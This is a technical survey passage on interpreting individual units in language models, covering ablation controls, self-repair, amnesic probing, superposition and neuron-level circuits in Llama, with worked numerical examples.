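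### Units that recur across separately trained models

Another way to nominate units needs no labels. If several models learn the same task from different data and random starting weights, a behaviour that appears in all of them is probably useful for the task. Dalvi and colleagues therefore trained three translation models per language pair and scored each unit by its best match in another model:

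score(unit j in model i) = highest correlation between the activations of j and of any unit in another model

In one translation study, researchers zeroed units in ranked order and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Zeroing the top 50 of 2,000 units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Rankings based on a single model, such as ranking by variance, shared less than 10% of their top 50 units with this ranking, and zeroing their top units lowered BLEU less.

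Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same idea on models with 500 units in the top encoder layer. Zeroing the top 50 units again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. They zeroed units only after the encoder had read the whole sentence, so their experiment leaves out any effect a unit has on later words through the LSTM's gates.

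Many of the highest-ranked units had little to do with grammar. In an English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in one top unit's activation, and the word's identity explained 94% of the variance in another's.

Zeroing the units that Dalvi and colleagues' probes ranked highest lowered BLEU less than zeroing the top correlated units, but more than zeroing the bottom ones. The probes may still have chosen well, because they picked units that help predict a tag, whereas BLEU measures the whole translation. A model can translate many sentences well after losing some information about parts of speech. A fairer test would measure errors that involve the tag.

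Bau and colleagues came close to such a test with verb tense. They took the encoder unit that best predicted the tense of the translated verb and set it to a value calculated from its mean activations on the two tenses. In an English–Spanish model, this changed past to present in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%. In most of the remaining cases, the English verb no longer matched any word with a tense. At the best setting, the change lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Grammatical number and gender were harder to control, with success rates of 37% and 21% using five units each.

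Random damage would be unlikely to turn so many past-tense verbs into present-tense ones, so this result is stronger evidence than a fall in BLEU. But in one example sentence, changing the tense took a value of −20 in French and −50 in Chinese, although an LSTM activation always lies between −1 and 1. Those two examples show how the decoder responds to values the unit could never take, and it may use the unit differently on ordinary text.

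### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit in language processing comes from an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews. The model learned only to predict text, but one of its units separated positive from negative reviews very well. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much a sentiment classifier depends on this unit. They trained classifiers on the activations of all units, all units except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

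| Units | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered the score by at most 0.7 points and raised it slightly on one dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these gave a better classifier than the sentiment unit alone. They conclude that a good deal of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network.

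That conclusion is sound, but the comparison with random sets is a little unfair, since a classifier with 100 inputs has a large advantage over a classifier with one. It is still unusual for a single unit to get within about three points of the full network. The experiment retrained the classifier each time and never changed the language model. It therefore shows that the unit is replaceable as a source of information about sentiment, but not whether the language model uses it to predict the next word.

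### When ablation misses a unit that matters

Zeroing one of two interchangeable units does not change the model's output. The ten units that track the most recent noun are an example of this redundancy. Ablating units in groups can address the problem, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of units. A tagger with 50 units has 1,225 pairs, and one layer of BERT has 294,528.

In deeper models, later layers can also make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the preferred next word in a language model with 7 billion parameters. It also measured how much replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts lowered that score. On most prompts and in most layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least as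 much because an ablation also disrupts the layers above.

McGrath and colleagues found two ways a model can compensate for an ablation. In the examples they examined, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. The researchers had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only source of such compensation.

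*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed. The compensation was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot. Part of it comes from the final normalisation step, which can scale up the remaining contributions once a head is gone.

The word "repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does not. In their account, the later units respond to the earlier signal in the same way all the time, and an ablation merely changes the strength of that signal. They describe a later unit's effect as

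E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where λ is the strength of the signal, own_r is the part of the effect that does not depend on it, and γ_r is how strongly unit r responds. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested followed this straight line.

For example, suppose an early unit adds 2 to the B-LOC score and a later unit always subtracts half of whatever the early unit adds, for a net effect of 2 − 1 = 1. If a researcher zeroes the early unit, both terms become 0 and the score falls by 1. The later unit's weights and rule have not changed, although anyone who expected a fall of 2 would say that it had repaired half the damage.

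Whichever account is right, a small drop after ablation means that the output depends little on the unit, though the unit may still have a function. This kind of self-repair needs later layers, so it cannot occur within a single word in a one-layer tagger, but it could occur in a transformer tagger, which has many layers.

### When ablation does general damage

Ablation can also make a unit look more important for a tag than it is, because almost any large change to a network makes it worse at everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six language-model tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task they used attribution scores to choose a set of components, zeroed them, and compared the result with a random set of the same size and type:

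necessity = (accuracy with random set zeroed − accuracy with chosen set zeroed) / original accuracy

For attention heads and feed-forward blocks, zeroing the chosen sets usually did more damage than zeroing random ones, so they would have passed the usual test. But zeroing the set chosen for one task hurt that task almost exactly as much as zeroing the set chosen for another. With one of the two attribution methods, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. The sets consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which every task needs.

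Sets of single feed-forward neurons were much more specific. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons. But the sets were not very consistent across a task's examples. The neurons chosen for at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons chosen for any one example.

An ablation in a tagger needs two controls: a random set of units, and the units for a different tag. The experiments on entity tags by Xin and colleagues included the different-tag control but not the random one. Ablating the random set should change the activations about as much as ablating the units being tested. If most neurons in a layer are near zero on any given word, zeroing 50 random ones hardly changes the network, so almost any set of active neurons will look important by comparison.

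### Removing a property instead of a unit

When many units share a property, a researcher can remove the property itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by training a linear probe for the property and deleting the direction that the probe uses. For a single direction w, the new vector is

h′ = h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, −1), then h′ = (2, 2). The probe's score w · h falls from 2 to 0, although neither unit is zero. Zeroing the first unit is the special case w = (1, 0). In general the method changes every unit a little, so it can show that a property matters but not which units encode it.

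Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property again. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the two steps, training a probe and removing the direction it uses, until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. This is called iterative nullspace projection. They applied it to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

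| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity types | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
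| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Word prediction was so accurate at the start because BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, the pattern for parts of speech and entity types was similar.

The most interesting result is for phrase boundaries. A probe could predict them from BERT's vectors with about 84% accuracy, but removing them did not hurt word prediction, so at this layer BERT encodes them without using them to predict words. The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions and left almost nothing of BERT's vectors.

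As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Word prediction accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure for removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that deleting a probe's direction can fail as a removal method even under ideal conditions. Suppose the activations contain some features that identify a property perfectly and others that only correlate with it. A probe trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin will often use both, because the correlated features help with the words closest to the boundary. Deleting the probe's direction then also removes part of the correlated features.

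They tested this with classifiers they had trained to ignore a particular property. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Removing negation should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

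Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which is the difference between the mean vector of words with that label and the mean vector of all other words. Probeless uses the same difference in mean activation to rank units, while mean projection applies it to the whole vector. The table shows word prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal.

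| What they removed | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by repeated probes | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

When repeated probes were used to remove the property, removing random directions did more damage in two of the three cases, so those cases are no evidence that BERT uses the property. Mean projection needed to remove at most 45 directions, and removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results.

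These controls account for general damage but only partly address Kumar and colleagues' objection. If place names often follow prepositions, their mean vector will also reflect the preceding preposition. Mean projection will then remove some information about the preposition along with the property, and a comparison with random directions cannot detect this.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke the damage down by the type of word BERT had to predict. After mean projection of the broad parts of speech, accuracy on determiners fell from 88% to 21%, while accuracy on verbs did not change. The average over all words, 86.9%, does not show this difference.

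## Which units to study in a transformer

Mean projection removes a direction from BERT's hidden vectors, and a direction usually has nonzero components in every coordinate. Most studies of BERT's units instead rank single coordinates. Whether it makes sense to interpret a coordinate individually depends on where it is in the transformer.

### Two places to look in each layer

Each layer of a transformer adds two vectors to a word's hidden state. Leaving out normalisation,

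r_i = r_{i−1} + a_i + m_i

where r_i is the hidden state after layer i, a_i comes from attention and m_i comes from the feed-forward block. The hidden-state dimensions are the entries of r, and the feed-forward neurons are the entries of h, the vector that the weight matrix W_2 turns into the block's output, m = h W_2. One layer of BERT has 768 hidden-state dimensions and 3,072 feed-forward neurons.

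Multiplying h by W_2 is the same as adding up one fixed vector per neuron. Neuron n adds h_n w_n to the hidden state, where w_n is its row of W_2. In the last layer of a transformer tagger, and again ignoring normalisation, the neuron therefore has a direct contribution to each tag:

contribution of neuron n to tag j = h_n × (w_n · W_j)

For example, if w_n is (2, −1) and the output weights for B-LOC are (1, 0.5), the dot product is 1.5, and an activation of 0.8 adds 1.2 to the B-LOC score. The dot product corresponds to the output weight in the LSTM tagger, so the same sensitivity calculation applies to feed-forward neurons.

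Newer models such as Llama 3 compute h from two products:

h = (x W_up) * SiLU(x W_gate), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The second factor acts as a gate on the first, so a neuron can be defined either before or after gating. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* uses the entries of x W_up, before the gate, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the product h. The product can be negative, so some researchers describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call the two signs poles.

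### Rotating the hidden state

Suppose a hidden state has only two dimensions. The first is high on place names, and the second is positive on plural nouns and negative on singular ones. If we rotate every hidden state by the same angle, (x, y) becomes (0.8x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.8y). The table shows invented values for three words before and after the rotation. The last two columns show the result of then applying a nonlinearity, max(0, ·), to each number.

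| Word | Original | Rotated | Original, after max | Rotated, after max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad | (5, 0) | (4, 3) | (5, 0) | (4, 3) |
| officials | (0, 5) | (−3, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, 4) |
| official | (0, −5) | (3, −4) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

Without the nonlinearity, the rotation doesn't change the tags as long as the output weights are rotated too. With output weights of (2, 0) for B-LOC, "Baghdad" scores 10 and "officials" scores 0 before the rotation. Rotating the weights gives (1.6, 1.2), and the scores are still 1.6 × 4 + 1.2 × 3 = 10 and 1.6 × (−3) + 1.2 × 4 = 0. The two networks give every sentence the same tags, and training favors neither, but the first dimension represents place names in one and a mixture of places and number in the other.

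The effect of ablation also depends on the choice of basis. Zeroing the first dimension of the original network removes the place-name signal and leaves the number signal intact. Zeroing the first dimension of the rotated network leaves "Baghdad" with a B-LOC score of 3.6 and "officials" with 4.8.

With the nonlinearity, the two versions are no longer equivalent, because no later weight matrix can turn the last column back into the one before it. A matrix that turned (3, 0) into (0, 0) would have to multiply the first number by zero. It would then turn (4, 3) and (0, 4) into multiples of the same vector, but they need to become (5, 0) and (0, 5), which point in different directions. A function that acts on each number separately therefore makes the individual coordinates matter, and researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis. Feed-forward neurons have one, and so do LSTM units, because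 the gates and tanh act entry by entry.

Most components of a transformer read and write the hidden state through weight matrices, so the case for studying its individual coordinates is weaker. The coordinates are not completely arbitrary, because normalisation steps usually multiply each one by its own learned factor, and optimisers such as Adam scale the training step for each weight separately. Either could encourage a property to line up with a coordinate, but neither forces it to. In BERT's final layer, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in single units, which fits the argument against favouring coordinates.

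### Superposition and learned features

A privileged basis makes properties more likely to line up with individual neurons, but a neuron can still respond to unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2022) asked why neurons match clean features in some models but rarely seem to in large language models. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent several properties, provided that those properties seldom occur together.

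Two units can represent three properties if the properties' directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0) for place names, (−0.5, 0.87) for verbs and (−0.5, −0.87) for numerals. Taking the dot product of the hidden vector with a property's direction, and setting negative results to zero, shows whether the property is present. A place name gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. A word with two of the properties would give 0.5 for each, half the correct value. Neither unit represents a single property, since the first is 1 on place names and −0.5 on verbs and numerals, and the second is 0.87 on verbs and −0.87 on numerals.

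If superposition is common, researchers have to untangle the activations before they can name anything. A sparse autoencoder does this by computing

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where x is the activation vector, g is a nonlinearity such as max(0, ·), and f is a much longer vector of learned features. Training adjusts the weights so that a second matrix can rebuild x from f while nearly all of f is zero. In the example above, f would ideally have one entry for each of the three properties. Anthropic (2023) trained such networks on a one-layer transformer, on the grounds that polysemantic neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

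According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Geva and colleagues later found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied the feed-forward neurons of the Pythia language models with sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, the property has a dedicated neuron, and if accuracy keeps rising with k, the property is spread over several. They found clear cases of both, along with many polysemantic neurons. The method resembles the search for the best k units in BERT, but it examines feed-forward neurons, which are more likely to be individually meaningful than the BERT units.

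### Neurons for parts of speech and semantic roles

The most direct recent evidence on grammar comes from *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (November 2025), which looks for feed-forward neurons in Llama-3-8B that affect the part of speech of the next word. It uses unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. Many of these could continue with more than one part of speech, so the researchers had another language model write ten continuations of each and kept only the sentences where the next word was always the same part of speech.

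For each opening, they used integrated gradients to find the top 5% of neurons in every layer. They then kept the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often for each of four parts of speech, and used a chi-squared test to discard those that appeared equally often for all four. This left 5,228 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, or 1.1%. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when the same number of random neurons in each layer were disabled. This happened most often when the model had predicted an adjective (59.2%) and least often when it had predicted a noun.

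The researchers disabled the whole set at once, so the four parts of speech differ only in the test sentences. The figures therefore do not show that some neurons matter for verbs and others for nouns. The random control is also weak, because the 5,228 neurons had to be influential in many sentences to get onto the list. A better control would be equally influential neurons that failed the chi-squared test. The careful choice of openings helps, since a change in part of speech there usually means an unlikely continuation.

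In a second test, a classifier predicted the next word's part of speech from which of the selected neurons had high attributions. With 97 neurons from the last layer, it was right 91% of the time. However, the attributions are for the word the model was about to predict, so the classifier's inputs already depend on the answer, which makes the result less impressive.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. They froze GPT-2 and Pythia models and trained a small output layer to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the first and last word of the answer in the sentence. To select neurons, they ran principal component analysis on the feed-forward activations and took the neurons with the largest weights in the components that separated the roles. They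 then zeroed each role's neurons, without retraining, and measured the change in F1 on questions about that role. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Role | Role neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Agent | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Agent | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 | +0.4 |
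| Pythia-70M | Agent | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Agent | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia-410M | Agent | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Pythia-410M | Time | −1.2 | +0.2 |

Neurons for the agent, the one who acts, mattered a great deal in the smallest model of each family and hardly at all in the larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread this information more widely. Time neurons showed the opposite trend in GPT-2, so the conclusion does not hold for semantic roles in general. Larger models may also still have important agent neurons that the selection method misses, because principal components give more weight to neurons with large variance.

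They also trained four small models and zeroed the agent neurons in these before training them further on the questions. This lowered the score in the two smallest models and raised it in the two largest, by 14.4 points in one case. Each result comes from a single run, so a gain that large needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

Neither experiment used a trained tagger. Llama-3-8B predicts the next word, and the frozen GPT-2 models have an output layer that marks one answer per question. That layer scores every word, much as a tagger's does, but the neurons below it were trained to predict text. A tagger trained on entity tags could concentrate the information in fewer neurons or spread it over more.

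### Agreement circuits in Llama 3.1

A study of subject-verb agreement, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the choice of unit itself. It appeared in January 2026 and used Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences follow four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers gave every unit a credit for the difference between the two scores, kept the k units with the highest credits, and set all the others to their mean. This set of k units is the circuit, and its faithfulness is

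(score difference with only the circuit − difference with no units) / (difference in the full model − difference with no units)

"No units" means that every unit is set to its mean. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no units and 3.6 with the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that setting only the circuit's units to their means removes the model's preference for the right verb.

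When integrated gradients were used to assign credit, circuits of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the block's output, m. Since m is h W_2, the neurons and the entries of m hold the results of the same computation and differ mainly in their coordinates. This comparison is close to a direct test of the rotation argument, and the result strongly favours the neurons.

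Features from sparse autoencoders still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. The gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which computes activation times gradient but changes how the gradient passes through some operations:

- In a normalisation step, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- In SiLU, which equals z × σ(z), it treats σ(z) as a constant.
- In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants.
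- Where the network multiplies two activations, it halves the gradient.

The last rule makes the credits sum to the neuron's output. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so activation times gradient gives each a credit of 6. The total is 12, twice the product. Halving the credits gives 3 and 3, which sum to 6.

RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in this experiment. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron separately at each word position. Lakretz and colleagues found a much smaller mechanism of two units in an LSTM, but the comparison is loose because they counted units that store the subject's number, while this circuit includes everything that helps to choose the verb.

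Four templates about singular and plural verbs are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, though further tests with Gemma 2 supported the same conclusion. The researchers also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 became active on the phrase before a state capital. Scaling its activation down or up could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

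### Groups of neurons that recur

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026) starts from the neurons rather than from a task chosen in advance, such as agreement. For each of ten million prompts, the researchers found the five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that most influenced the next word. They connected neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

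They then zeroed neurons on ten million new prompts and measured the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. A community explained a prompt if three conditions held for some set of layers:

1. Zeroing the community changed the prediction (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Zeroing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers also changed it (at least 0.7).
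3. Zeroing every neuron in those layers except the community largely preserved it (at most 0.2).

In the last two tests they left a few neurons untouched that influence a large share of all prompts.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". On prompts ending in "an", zeroing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-active neurons, out of 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. On "Diagnostic services play an", zeroing the six changed the prediction from "essential" to "crucial".

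The researchers also tried every subset of the six neurons. With all other neurons in the six layers zeroed, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, about the same as with all six. Removing the two that worked best together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Ablating one neuron at a time would have missed the whole group. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

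Some communities of neurons detect features similar to those a tagger needs. Nine neurons in the first seven layers detect the plural ending -s, and without them the model continues as if the noun were singular. Another eight, in the first two layers, detect the adverb ending -ly. Of the communities that a language model classified, only 2.9% were about grammar, but these covered 15.3% of the prompts explained by any classified community.

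The communities explained at least one layer's effect on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The researchers note that the method could miss many mechanisms because it looks only at the last word of each prompt and puts each neuron in a single group at a time. The result shows that small groups of neurons carry out some common grammatical operations, but how much of the model's other processing works the same way is still unknown.

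### How many meanings one neuron has

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, presented a broader challenge to superposition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. The neuron that responded to cats and cars also responds to other pointed, V-shaped outlines, so one description covers everything it does. In this account, most neurons with several meanings developed them from a single original meaning. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

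thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, in which about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata's work at OpenAI in 2023 interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate for that model, in which about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The 70% is a fairer comparison with the 1.7% than the 90% is, because the 90% is for another model and counts poles, but the tools and the standard for "interpretable" both changed between the two GPT-2 XL estimates.

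According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection is serious for taggers, because anyone who names a unit "place names" needs to know how it responds to people and organisations. "Pointed shapes" is a satisfying description of a neuron that responds to cats and cars, but the more a description is broadened to cover a unit's other responses, the harder it is to prove wrong.

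Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. To test sparsity, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons for each word and zeroed the rest. In one large Qwen model, which routes each word to a few blocks out of many, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by 2.9%.

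inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per word rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms and have more active neurons to explain for each word.

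*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the Gospel writer. These topics are unrelated, and the neuron's automated description does not mention the name "John", but the neuron raises the score of "John" in both contexts.

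One study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both results depend on how the study defined a concept and decided when two concepts are related. A neuron could also contribute one concept in one sentence and another in the next. Still, the output side is the one that matters for a neuron's direct contribution to a tag.

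Some neurons may represent different concepts in different ranges of activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) links each concept to a range of a neuron's values and intervenes only within that range. This controlled the chosen concept with much less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron did. The method would suit Dalvi and colleagues' verb unit, whose sign depends on the tense.

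### What speaks for learned features

Unlike neurons, sparse autoencoders need training, reconstruct activations imperfectly, and can split one property into several features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) makes the central argument for using them anyway, which is that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. A feature that combines many neurons can identify something that no single neuron represents.

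The agreement experiments support both sides. Neurons matched the learned features only after the researchers changed the attribution rule, and the experiments tested only one kind of grammatical decision. In the 90% of prompts without a neuron community, the computation may also be spread over many neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Taggers always come with labelled examples, so a probe is likely to detect a known tag better than a single neuron. Neurons are more useful for finding out how the model computes the tag.

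### What this means for studies of BERT's dimensions

The studies of BERT by Durrani and colleagues, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, Antverg and Belinkov, and Stańczak and colleagues all used hidden-state dimensions. The rotation argument affects only some of their findings.

The accuracy of a linear probe on a whole layer does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a probe without penalties can rotate its weights to match. The same is true of results that count directions, such as the finding that mean projection removes at most 45 of them.

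Counts of units, however, depend on the coordinates as much as on the model. This applies to Durrani and colleagues' findings that 400 of BERT's dimensions suffice for part-of-speech tags and that XLNet needs fewer units per tag than other models. In the two-dimensional example, the place-name signal takes one unit before the rotation and two after it. The L1 penalty also depends on the coordinates. The weights (2, 0) before the rotation and (1.6, 1.2) after it make the same predictions and have the same L2 penalty, but the L1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.8. A rotation can therefore change whether a tag looks focused or distributed in the hidden state without changing what the model computes.

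Comparisons between languages in one multilingual model are more reliable, since every language uses the same coordinates. If French and Spanish share many of their top units for grammatical number, the directions for number in the two languages are probably similar, though the exact percentage of shared units would change in other coordinates.

A random rotation can show how much a count depends on BERT's own coordinates. A researcher multiplies all the activations by the rotation, repeats the ranking, and trains a probe on the top 400 rotated coordinates. If the probe does as well as it did on the original 400, the original dimensions are no more informative than those chosen after a random rotation. If it does clearly worse, part-of-speech information is aligned with the model's coordinates, and the units deserve more attention.

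Repeating the studies with feed-forward neurons would take more data. BERT has 36,864 of them, so a probe for 44 part-of-speech tags would need about 1.6 million weights, compared with 439,000 for the pooled hidden-state dimensions. The larger probe could also memorise words more easily. Testing one layer at a time, with 3,072 neurons and about 135,000 weights, would keep the probe smaller than the one Durrani and colleagues used.

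## Why the methods disagree

Ranking the same units by probe weight, by contribution and by ablation often produces different lists, partly because of noise and mistakes and partly because the methods measure different things. These differences are easy to calculate in an invented tagger with four units.

### A tagger with four units

The tagger has two tags, Entity and O, and four units, a, b, c and d. It outputs Entity when this difference is positive:

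entity score − O score = a + b + 0 × c + 0.5 × d − 2.5

Half of the words belong to entities. Units a and b are 1 on those words and −1 on all others, while unit c is 2 on those words and −2 on all others. Unit d is 5 on every word. The difference is therefore 2 on entities and −2 on other words, so the tagger is always right.

| Measure | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (output weight × difference in mean activation) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
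| Difference in mean activation (Probeless) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Relative probe weight, L2 penalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Relative probe weight, L1 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient on an entity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Entities that lose their tag when the unit is zero | none | none | none | all |

Sensitivity picks out a and b, the only units whose changes from word to word affect the tag. Probeless and the penalised probes rank c first, although the tagger ignores it, because they favour units with large activations. Standardising the activations would only bring c level with a and b, because all three would then be 1 on entities and −1 elsewhere, and nothing in the activations shows that the tagger ignores c.

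Zeroing a or b alone lowers the difference on entities from 2 to 1, so their tags stay the same. Zeroing d lowers it to −0.5, so every entity is tagged O. Someone who zeroed one unit at a time and counted the changed tags would conclude that the tagger depends only on d. But d has the same value on every word, so it carries no information about which words are entities. Activation times gradient also ranks d first, because it estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero.

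Two more experiments correct the earlier conclusions. Setting both a and b to zero makes the difference 0 on every word, so the tagger can no longer tell entities from other words. Setting d to its mean of 5 changes nothing.

The number of changed tags also depends on the winning tag's lead. If the constant in the formula were −3.8 instead of −2.5, the entity score would lead by only 0.7 on entities, and zeroing a alone would turn all of them into O. Units a and b would then look essential, even though their activations and output weights had not changed.

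*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses two rankings that differ in the same way. One scores each entry of an attention head's output by zeroing it and measuring how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. The other, information gain, sorts an entry's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about a label. In the four-unit tagger, the information gain is 1 bit for each of a, b and c and zero for d. It is calculated without the model's output, so it cannot separate c from a and b, the two units that matter.

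### Redundant and constant units in language models

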